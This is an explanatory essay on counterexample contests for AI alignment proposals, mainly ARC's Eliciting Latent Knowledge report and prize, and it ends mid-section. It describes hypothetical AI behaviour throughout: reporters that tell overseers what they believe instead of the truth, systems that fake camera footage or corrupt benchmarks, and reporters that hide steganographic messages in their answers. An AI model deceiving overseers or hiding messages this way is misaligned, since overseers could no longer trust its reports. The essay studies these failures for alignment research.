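# Counterexample contests for AI alignment proposals, and whether their results can measure the field's ability to judge such proposals

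## Why alignment proposals are tested by counterexample

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it deceives or flatters people, change the training and measure again. But some proposed methods are for systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Nobody can yet run an experiment that would show whether these methods work, so researchers test them by argument. One person proposes a method, and another looks for a counterexample, which is a consistent, concrete description of how the world or a model could be, in which the method gives a clearly bad result.

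The best documented case is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer honestly about information it has but its overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit that ran a prize contest for solutions in early 2022.

### Proposals that experiment cannot yet judge

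A *conceptual proposal* is a proposed alignment method that people must for now judge by argument, because they cannot yet test it on the systems or under the conditions it is meant for. The definition depends on how people evaluate the work, not on how much abstract thought went into it. The philosopher Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, using relativity as an example. Einstein's theory was an enormous conceptual step, but it doesn't count as conceptual in this sense because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics. In philosophy or futurism, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and the answer either comes too late to help or never comes.

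In 2018, for example, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. No AI system could then hold such a debate in ordinary language, so assessing the idea meant reasoning about whether a dishonest debater could win. Researchers have since tried versions of it on real models. Carlsmith notes that some conceptual work becomes testable in this way as AI systems improve, which means that a proposal that is conceptual now may not be later.

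The fullest recent explanation of why researchers can't just wait for that date, or rely on experiments with current models, is *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers would like to observe whether a very capable system, once deployed, takes harmful actions when it has the chance, but nobody can safely set up that observation. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and the behaviour of weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how far those results apply to the very capable system, and no experiment can settle that. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues still held that researchers could test alignment methods reliably only on weaker-than-human models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they write out their intentions or deceive clumsily.

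Scientists in other fields can tolerate bad judgement because later results correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and the field gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. The mistake slowed their work. With alignment, Bowkis and colleagues argue, a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work at roughly human level and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

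Experiments on current models still have value, and Carlsmith, for one, expects a great deal from them. But for some proposals, passing a test is only weak evidence that the proposal works, because the failure people fear would look like a pass. The central story in the ELK report describes this kind of failure.

### The diamond and the camera

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its many sensors and moving parts can work together to stop a robbery in ways too complicated for a person to direct, so the owner trains an AI system to run it. The core of the system is a model called the *predictor*, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor. People rate the forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The vault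 then carries out the action sequence whose forecast video the second model rates highest.

The weak point is that the ratings are based on the video. Suppose one sequence of actions stops the thief, while another lets the diamond go and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. Both videos end with a diamond on the screen, so both get the same rating. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The owner sees a diamond and marks the run as a success, which trains the system towards helping thieves who use this trick.

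Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around any set of sensors, and because the owner would always be competing with the system that guards the diamond.

If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. Their alternative is to attach a second output to the same computation, the *reporter*, which answers human questions about what is really happening, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. An owner with a trustworthy reporter could reject any plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the theft worked.

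### Why the training data cannot tell two reporters apart

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can judge with confidence. A weak AI system runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude and visible. People write down the right answers and train the reporter on them, hoping it will still answer correctly when the plans become too clever for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but then describe two quite different reporters that the training could produce.

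The desired outcome is a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The alternative is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person looking at the same video and actions would believe and gives that as its answer. Astral Codex Ten describes these as two rules the model might have learned, either to tell the truth or to tell people what they think is true.

For a situation *x*, let *t(x)* be the direct translator's answer and *h(x)* the answer a person would reach from the evidence. People write the training labels, so every label is *h(x)*. The designers include only situations that people judge correctly, so if the predictor is also right about them, *t(x) = h(x)* for every training example. Training penalises a reporter for the gap between its answers and the labels. That gap is zero on every example for both a reporter that answers *t(x)* and one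 that answers *h(x)*, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The two reporters differ only where *h(x) ≠ t(x)*, and there the person who would write the label is fooled.

| Situation | A person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief stopped, diamond in place | Safe | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Diamond visibly gone | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Yes |
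| Diamond gone, camera faked beyond human detection | Safe | Stolen | Safe | No |

Collecting more examples of the first two kinds changes nothing. And if a person mislabels even one faked video as safe, the human simulator reproduces the error and scores better than the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned to the same point when it judged the contest. Its *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one with the diamond safe and one with the diamond stolen and the camera hacked. The observations are identical in both, so the human simulator gives identical answers.

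This is a counterexample in the sense the field uses. Christiano and colleagues described a reporter that does perfectly in training and afterwards reports a stolen diamond as safe. They ran no experiment, and they did not show that training would produce this human simulator or estimate how likely that was. For them, a plausible case of this sort is enough to send the proposer back to work, however unlikely it may be. They write that this procedure has a role in their own research like that of proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones.

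*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized the argument. It models the developer, the AI system and its surroundings as a diagram of causes and effects, and its example uses computer code instead of the vault. A model learns from a human engineer's correct labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. It may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, which differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. The paper proves that a training strategy may produce a simulator of the evaluator even when the evaluator never errs in training, provided that the evaluator would err elsewhere and that the strategy does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally on the training cases. If the evaluator does err in training, in a way the model can learn, training is guaranteed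 to produce the simulator.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For flawless feedback, it shows only that a bad outcome *may* happen, and this result depends heavily on the condition about indifference. The theorem may well not apply to a method that examines the model's internal workings, or that favours one reporter over the other for some reason besides its answers. ELK proposals often aim to do one of these things.

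### When the model's concepts are not the human's

We have assumed so far that a direct translation exists and is easy to state. Christiano and colleagues start with a case where both are true. A person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead record what is at each point in space. To translate, the reporter goes through the points, finds the diamond and checks which of the person's three options its location falls under.

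A *concept mismatch* (the ELK report's term is "ontology mismatch") arises when the predictor's concepts differ so much from a person's that there is no such simple rule. For example, the predictor might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes. It is then unclear what the reporter should consult when somebody asks what the robber believed. Christiano and colleagues are less worried about tidy differences, such as a model that represents the world as atoms where people think in objects, than about messy ones. Their example in 2021 was large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal computation but found a lot of it unrecognisable. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the ELK report, names the mapping between an AI's model of the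 world and a human's as the core difficulty.

The concept mismatch also means that favouring simple models in training may not solve the two-reporters problem. If translation is short, a preference for simplicity should select the direct translator, which only has to read off a conclusion the predictor has already reached, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole train of thought. But if the reporter has to assemble "the diamond" from entries for individual atoms, imitating a person may be simpler, and the same preference then selects the wrong reporter. Friedl and colleagues exclude concept mismatch from their proof by assuming that developers and model share one list of variables, so the ambiguity between the two reporters exists even when the concepts match perfectly, and mismatch is an additional problem.

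### What it would mean to get better at judging proposals

The field therefore relies heavily on people's ability to judge arguments. *Verification capacity* is the field's ability to tell sound proposals from flawed ones with a given amount of time and effort. It requires accepting sound proposals as well as rejecting flawed ones, so a reviewer who rejected everything would be useless despite never letting a flawed proposal through.

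A related term, the *generation–verification gap*, is the difference in difficulty between producing good work and recognising it. The term is used mostly in research on language models, where it has exact definitions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares how often a single answer from a model is correct with how often a verifier that sees several of the model's answers picks a correct one. The gap is the second rate minus the first. If a model solved 40 of 100 problems on single attempts, and a verifier choosing among its attempts got 55 right, the gap would be 15 percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) allows the generator and the verifier to be different models, which is closer to a research field, where one person proposes and another objects.

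*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap between producing something and judging it. A factual gap is the difference between recalling the capital of France and confirming that it is Paris. A computational gap exists when a problem's solution is hard to find but quick to check. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise great prose but can't write it. The first two kinds have correct answers to score against, but the third has no objective measure. Conceptual proposals don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Whether a training method would yield an honest reporter is a factual matter, but nobody has the right answer when they need to judge the proposal. So nobody can measure the field's ability to verify proposals by counting its correct verdicts, and an indirect indicator would be valuable.

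A measure of how well the field judges proposals would be valuable soon, because proposals are becoming cheap to produce. ARC's contest drew 197 from people, many more than a small group would normally have to judge at once, and AI systems can produce far more. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, and the agents produced more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them. The project could handle that many because it used benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, to decide which methods worked. Chen and colleagues name ELK as the kind of problem for which no such measure exists.

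Without a benchmark, evaluation depends on reviewers, and the volume of work is only one of their problems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors left in the systems' work will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Reviewers could improve and still fall behind. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual work, judging by how long disagreements last in philosophy and politics, though he is hopeful that automated experimental research could improve the tools for it.

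Contests and published exchanges leave a measurable record. The *time to break* is the interval between the date of a proposal and the date of the first accepted counterexample to it, and it can also be counted in hours of work. A counterexample's *depth* is how much it rules out: one wording of a proposal, one version, a family of proposals that share a central idea, or the problem as posed. If the time to break gets shorter over several years, or the counterexamples get deeper, does that show that the field has become better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones?

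## How a builder–breaker round is played

Christiano and colleagues turned the search for counterexamples into a research method by treating it as a game. A *builder* proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and a *breaker* describes how it might fail. Both players in the ELK report are imaginary, so the same three researchers write both sides' moves.

### The five steps

A *round* runs as follows, with the SmartVault as the example:

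1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a sketch of a world where the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training would produce in that world, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, here the human simulator.
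5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. They can ask for more details and look for an inconsistency among them, or argue that the strategy would produce the wanted reporter after all.

If the builder wins this argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. Before looking for one, the researchers often return to step 3, because the builder may be able to use an idea from the bad reporter to improve the wanted one.

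A test case only has to specify the details that could affect the outcome. In the ELK report, the breaker specifies how the predictor and the people who label the data reason, using a Bayes net for both. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage on a wire is, with arrows from each variable to the ones that depend on it. For each variable, it gives the probability of every value, given the values of the variables that point to it. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the variables it can observe and calculates the probabilities of the values of all the others.

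Let *v₁* be the footage so far, *a* the planned actions and *v₂* the forecast footage. To forecast *v₂*, the predictor works out *z*, its view of everything else that is going on. The direct translator's answer is some function *f(z)*. The human simulator instead computes *P_H(answer | v₁, a, v₂)*, the probability that a person's own Bayes net would give to an answer after that person had seen the footage and the actions. It ignores *z*, so its answers leave out anything the predictor has worked out that doesn't appear on the screen.

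Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify *f* in general, or even say why it should exist. They think the breaker doesn't need a general definition if it chooses cases where the right answer is obvious. They also accept that no real model would reason so neatly, but they still require the strategy to work on a predictor of this kind because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. They expect messier systems to reason like this at least some of the time, and they doubt that the messiness would make honesty easier to train.

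### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker must argue that the reporter gave a bad answer despite knowing better, which involves three conditions.

The model has to understand the question, and it is enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Its answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete and the situation is a central example of its type. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has clearly committed a robbery, but people could disagree about whether it is robbery to replace the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. Finally, the model has to know that its answer is wrong. The clearest evidence of this is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

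Suppose the predictor forecasts that the screen will show a diamond because it forecasts that a convincing fake will replace the real one. It can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room". If its reporter outputs "the diamond is still in the room", all three conditions hold.

These conditions protect the builder. The breaker can't win with a theft that the model itself failed to notice, or with a puzzle about what counts as the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues would regard a strategy whose only remaining failures were debatable as very promising. They also set aside some trick cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Such a reporter could fit the training data perfectly, but they expect the usual techniques for discouraging arbitrary exceptions to deal with it.

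### One sequence, from easy questions to a limited budget

The human simulator gives the answer an onlooker would reach from the video and the actions, so it defeats every strategy that relies only on an onlooker's labels.

The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than an observer does. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the observers, and records what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator's label records the tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observer now answers wrongly in training, while the direct translator answers correctly.

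The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer. A person came up with the trick, so a simulated person who checked all hundred weaknesses would find it. Perfect checking isn't feasible in general, because an operator can quickly encrypt a message that an equally clever observer would take impossibly long to recover. So the breaker settles for a reporter that makes the best inferences it can using human concepts.

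Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough to match the direct translator's score. If the predictor correctly predicts that the hacked camera will look normal, it must have identified the weakness the operator used, and a reporter that shares its computation can identify it too. If the predictor misses the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. Either way, no training example favours the direct translator. They acknowledge that this argument has important subtleties to do with speed.

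The failure appears after training, when the vault's AI system finds an attack that depends on physics no human knows. A quirk of the transistors corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the thorough human simulator lacks the concepts to recognise it. This break applies to every method whose labels come from unaided human understanding, whether the person is watching the vault or running it.

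If the limit is human understanding, the builder can try to extend it. AI assistants could help people propose hypotheses and run experiments until they understood the transistor attack themselves. Researchers have suggested several ways to train such assistants safely, including debate and *iterated amplification*, which repeatedly divides a hard task until a person can check each piece. These proposals are incomplete and may have serious problems, but the breaker grants that they work. An operator with the new knowledge can then stage attacks that the original human model doesn't cover, and the thorough simulator mislabels them in training.

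This time the break is about the amount of computation needed. *Gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, makes many small adjustments to a model's numerical settings to reduce its errors, and nobody has to understand the result. When people do science, they change their picture of the world in steps they can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues use the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might well take much more computation to train than a stronger version of AlphaFold.

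The researchers want a solution that adds little to the cost of training an AI system, because a developer who had to pay much more would be tempted to skip it. Within that budget, people and their assistants may never learn everything that the predictor knows. The bad reporter now imitates the best-informed person the budget could produce. It answers every training question correctly, as far as anyone can tell, but fails to report attacks that person couldn't understand. The researchers left the design of the assistants vague because they expected this counterexample to apply to every version. It wouldn't apply if a developer were willing to pay whatever it cost to teach people what the predictor knows.

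The builder could still reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accept this move as legal but don't see how to make it work. Whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a particular fact by a particular method, the breaker can say no, and it's hard to find a contradiction in those answers. So the break stands even though nobody has shown that the gap between science and gradient descent is this large.

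The builder then proposes *imitative generalisation*, which uses a search like gradient descent to find which change to people's own model of the world would most improve their predictions. The breaker responds that the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" (concept mismatch).

In the three breaks before that, the bad reporter is always a human simulator. Only the person it simulates improves, first by checking more thoroughly and then by learning more. Someone keeping a record could count these as three counterexamples or as one in three forms.

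### Why one failure is enough

Under the *worst-case standard*, the builder claims that a single strategy works in every plausible case. The breaker can refute this claim for a particular strategy by finding one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is.

Christiano and colleagues fear a sudden failure above human level, so they would like a strategy that works however large the models become and whatever they learn. They can't get one by extrapolating from current models. Paul Christiano had earlier given a practical reason as well, in *My research methodology* (2021). It is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can get through many ideas quickly. The stories can use extreme toy examples, because the algorithm is supposed to work in those too, and researchers don't have to predict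 what future AI will look like.

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm will surely go wrong under some conditions. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and admitted that this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out clearly why they can't. He would therefore also count it as a success if the failure stories could be combined into one simple case in which misalignment looks unavoidable. ARC has since moved to a narrower programme, which tries to explain mechanistically why neural networks behave as they do. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes this current programme as a specific bet that could turn out to be false within a year.

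Researchers use the game in place of proof or experiment to decide which ideas to drop, though it is less reliable than a proof. A computer scientist who shows that an algorithm is slow on some network of points can list every point and connection in it, and anyone can check the result. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that nobody can specify a story about the world so completely, because too much is going on in it. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree. Theorists rarely write out the whole network either, and early cryptographers told informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of security.

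The comparison with proof is weakest for proposals that survive. A proved theorem stays true however hard people look for exceptions. For a proposal on paper, Christiano hopes at most for a set of convincing arguments and several years in which people try to find a failure story and can't. He expects a lot of practical work after that, which could still reveal unforeseen problems.

### How Christiano judges a failure story

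The worst-case standard applies only to plausible cases. In *My research methodology*, Christiano treats a story as plausible if he can see no contradiction between it and anything he knows about the world. In one of his stories, people train an AI system by rating predicted videos, and the system gathers influence in ways they can't see and uses it to fake the videos. He thinks this is likely eventually but far from certain, and he still rejects the training method because of it.

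He tests a story by adding detail, because the details of an incoherent story should eventually contradict each other. Perhaps the system changes some configuration files, which creates a security hole, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Perhaps its task was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that people use to measure the cluster's performance.

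This happened to a story of his own that he had aimed at imitative generalisation. In the story, an AI system learns a model of the world in terms of atoms and predicts everything else by simulating them. Christiano noticed that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated in detail. The builder had therefore won, until Christiano changed the story so that the system reasons about some things only roughly, while still using concepts that are lower-level than people are used to, or simply alien. The original difficulty came back, and he returned to improving or replacing the algorithm. When a clash can't be repaired like this, he may write down the relevant fact as an explicit assumption and discard every story that violates it.

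In the comments, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, asked how Christiano knew when a failure story was good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that his bar was low and that he treated a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". Shah's deeper worry was that the breaker could win every round with the same general objection, that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm will learn or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances.

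Christiano answered that a general concern is only where he starts. A story has to describe how something bad happens, so he asks what kind of model the training produced, why it did well in training, and why it then does harm. Sometimes the answers contradict each other, in which case he abandons the story. Shah responded with a template in which the designers fail to consider some circumstance *C*, the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and then *C* occurs. He thought this met Christiano's test, since there would surely be some consistent way to fill it in.

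Christiano agreed that this was roughly his starting point, and said he would then ask what about the rule and the circumstance leads to disaster. He also agreed that deciding when to stop asking takes discretion. Nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one, so after a limited number of questions he has to accept that a story seems plausible enough. Shah said he couldn't reproduce those intuitions, though he meant this as a remark about himself and not a judgment of the method.

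The reply answers the simplest form of the objection, because a breaker who only repeats the general worry hasn't yet described a failure. But only the demand for more detail, not the demand for consistency, excludes Shah's template, and Christiano has no rule for how much detail is enough. If a researcher as familiar with this work as Shah couldn't apply the standard, other people's verdicts may well differ from Christiano's.

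### Informal and formal play

Christiano and colleagues usually start from a broad idea, such as labelling only the cases that people are sure about, rather than a precise proposal. The breaker tries to defeat every strategy based on that idea at once. If this is difficult, the builder adds details, which gives the breaker more to attack. The players can leave things vague as long as they could make them precise if asked, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal. If nobody could make a vague counterexample precise, that would be a warning that the players had trusted their intuitions too far.

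Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, develops this in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He describes an early game with informal plans and objections, and a late game with formal ones. If the breaker responds to a rough plan with a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes that as a good sign. A breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have produced a counterexample to all of it, so the small objection suggests that the plan is plausible on its own terms and needs more detail before anyone can judge it. But he allows that the breaker may have a vague feeling that the plan is hopeless and be able to put only small objections into words.

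Demski regards the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, and each is mainly responsible for avoiding one kind of error, either accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski also warns against reading a counterexample as a prediction. In his view, researchers have shown that rewards alone can't rule out that AI systems will *wirehead*, which means to seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing the task. Someone new to the field might conclude that researchers expect this to happen.

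The game doesn't have to use the worst-case standard either. A builder can argue that a plan will probably work, as long as they state the assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely. In Demski's example, a builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high for a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the builder can safely ignore that possibility.

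Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments on Demski's post that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI system that people reward for approaching a diamond. Turner conjectured that a model that had just finished ordinary training on prediction and imitation wouldn't represent its own training process in detail. Early rewards might then strengthen its concept of a diamond, and it might never develop an interest in the reward process. He wasn't sure that this was right, but he complained that players conclude that simple reward training won't work when they could ask which training conditions would make it work, and partly answer that by experiment.

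Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument. He compared the game to a search in which people expand the most promising options first and go back to neglected ones when they get stuck. He suggested that researchers who treat every counterexample as decisive and never go back are applying the method badly. When the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it as the next move. But Demski admitted that he is biased against such evidence, because he doesn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's models to highly capable ones. Turner accepted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and said that the neglect of experiments was most of his point.

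Demski's defence fits his own version of the game better than ARC's. If the players weigh probabilities, Turner can defend simple reward training by showing that the bad outcome is unlikely. Under ARC's worst-case standard, he has to show that it can't plausibly happen, and a conjecture about how training tends to go isn't enough. ARC's rules will therefore reject some methods that would have worked in practice. Christiano and colleagues accept this so that they don't have to rely on predictions about future models. Turner also claims that people habitually discard promising options and don't return to them, but that is a separate question, and neither he nor Demski had evidence to settle it.

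### Who decides that a round is over

Another commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that the results depend heavily on how plausible a failure must be to count. Almost no proposal can survive if anything logically and physically possible counts, but if only fairly likely failures count, the method becomes an ordinary check on whether a proposal will usually work. Christiano saw no need to draw a firm line. He said that as proposals improve, the most plausible remaining failure can become less and less plausible, until it is obviously not worth worrying about.

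No referee decides who wins. Christiano and colleagues write that they rarely need full precision before they feel they know who will win, and then they move on. This saves time for three people playing both sides, but it gives an outsider very little evidence for judging when a proposal broke.

The time to break for iterated amplification could be close to zero or more than four years, depending on which event counts as the break. In his exchange with Christiano, Shah recalled that in about 2016 people had raised a case that would be hard for it: translating between two languages with the help of people who each know only one of them. Christiano described the failure at length in 2020, in what Shah considered a clearer and more general version of the same objection. When Shah asked what had changed to make him start work on a different algorithm, Christiano replied that he had probably always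 been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail, although until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. He added that there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

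## What the ELK prize recorded

In the ELK report, three researchers played both builder and breaker and decided themselves when a round was over. For the prize, ARC kept the breaker's role and let anyone enter as a builder. ARC's only research staff at the time were Christiano and Xu. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and entered the contest himself, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Nobody designed it to measure how well the field judges proposals, so any evidence about that in its records is a by-product.

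### What a proposal had to survive

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. An entrant could win this without solving ELK, as long as the breaker had to assume something new about the world to break the strategy. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered before and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. It would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for new counterexamples or clarifications of the problem. Someone who sent in several proposals would get at least the prize for the best one, but perhaps not much more.

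ARC condensed its existing counterexamples into nine features of a possible world. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. In that world, translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complicated and take any amount of computation, while imitating a person is comparatively easy. The predictor's model of the world is enormous but follows from a short description, as a vast simulation can follow from a few physical laws. A model can predict what people will mistakenly believe about a question before it has computed the true answer. Some plans tamper with the sensors without looking suspicious, and there may be no later action that would reveal the tampering. As far as a person can tell, this tampering has nothing in common with the kinds people can catch.

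The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample, which every later entry would also have to handle.

### Proposals to gather more evidence

Before the contest opened, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already expanded the list with counterexamples to proposals from four people, whom it paid a total of $11,000. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* covers several ideas from this period, all of which try to catch tampering by collecting better evidence.

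One idea was to install a second set of sensors, keep their readings out of the predictor's training, and show them only to the people who answer the questions. ARC objected that training might then produce a better human simulator, which predicts every sensor's reading and gives the answer a person would reach from them. The AI system might easily work out where the extra sensors are, and even if it was unsure, it could still predict their readings.

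Rohin Shah and others suggested training a model to predict what any sensor would show from a description of it, so that people could consult many sensors nobody had built. But every sensor in the training data would be real. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, the model may predict what usually follows when somebody types a false description into the dataset, rather than what the sensor would show. Sensors might also detect nothing wrong. ARC imagined tiny machines that take the objects in the room apart and replace them with convincing fakes. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of cracking and produce a yolk.

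People could also investigate afterwards, with an AI system helping them design experiments. By then the equipment might be compromised, or the recommended experiment might itself tamper with an untouched vault and produce alarming evidence. A builder could reply that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than staging new tampering, so investigators should worry only when a short experiment produces alarming results. ARC answered by supposing that tampering that takes *10N + 100* steps takes *N* steps to expose. Investigators could then expose a 200-step job in 10 steps, but a 3,100-step job would take 300 steps to expose, which is long enough to stage a fresh 200-step job in a normal vault. A vault would therefore look less suspicious the more thoroughly it had been compromised.

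The last idea was to watch for actions that resemble the early steps of visible tampering. ARC described an AI system that first commits to a digital fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match. Any small change to the plan then cuts the power and prevents the tampering, so people have no visible version to compare it with.

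ARC claimed only that these failures were possible, and didn't think anyone had expected the ideas to survive every counterexample.

### What ARC received and paid

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, though it had offered up to $50,000. It also gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

Several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered in outline. ARC said the proposals converged more than it had expected. It could sort about 90% of them into a few families according to the counterexamples that broke them. In many cases, ARC probably had the counterexample before the entry arrived. The calendar time to break for such an entry is zero, however long ARC first took to find the counterexample.

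### Hidden messages in the answers

Because the human simulator can't distinguish situations that look identical on camera, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can pass this test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that fit the video, then answering as if that world were real. Its answers vary but contain no information about the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best of these entries an honorable mention.

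Sixteen of ARC's prizewinning individuals and teams tried to reward only useful variation. They proposed training a second AI system to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when its answers help. The direct translator describes what is happening in a simple form, so its answers should help a lot. Random answers should help much less, especially if the second system has too little computing power to work out how the reporter generated them.

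This breaks because the reporter can hide messages in its answers, which is called *steganography*. "The diamond is in the room" means the same as "the room contains the diamond", so a reporter that chooses between them can pass on one bit about the predictor's state with each answer. It can also hide bits in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, because people can't tell when those answers are arbitrary. ARC thought channels like these were essentially always available. It gave entries that broke this way only an honorable mention, because it hadn't had to assume anything substantially new about the world to break them.

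Many entrants tried to close these channels. Some stripped each answer down to its meaning or allowed only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to different questions to be consistent. The reporter would then have to describe a whole coherent world, and hiding a message in that description could take a lot of computation. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar designed a system whose predictor could learn about the scene only by asking the reporter questions. To discourage hidden messages, they suggested penalising answers that were long, unusually varied or unlike a person's.

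ARC's second break relies on facts that nothing else depends on. A reporter could encode its message in answers about the far side of the moon, because those answers wouldn't contradict its answers about the vault. A builder can ban irrelevant questions, but in a possible robbery where tampering is plausible, the video leaves many details of the scene open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code too.

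ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always hide messages this way without too much computation. It regarded the idea that this was possible as a substantive new assumption about the world, so it gave prizes to the proposals that required that assumption to break them. Both breaks use steganography, but ARC's awards depended on how much it had to assume for the steganography to work.

### A reporter that changes its answers gradually

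Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and a quarter of a second on the third. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so a person watching the video doesn't see it happen. The events in the room are almost the same as on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the human simulator's answers switch abruptly from "the diamond was stolen" to "all is well".

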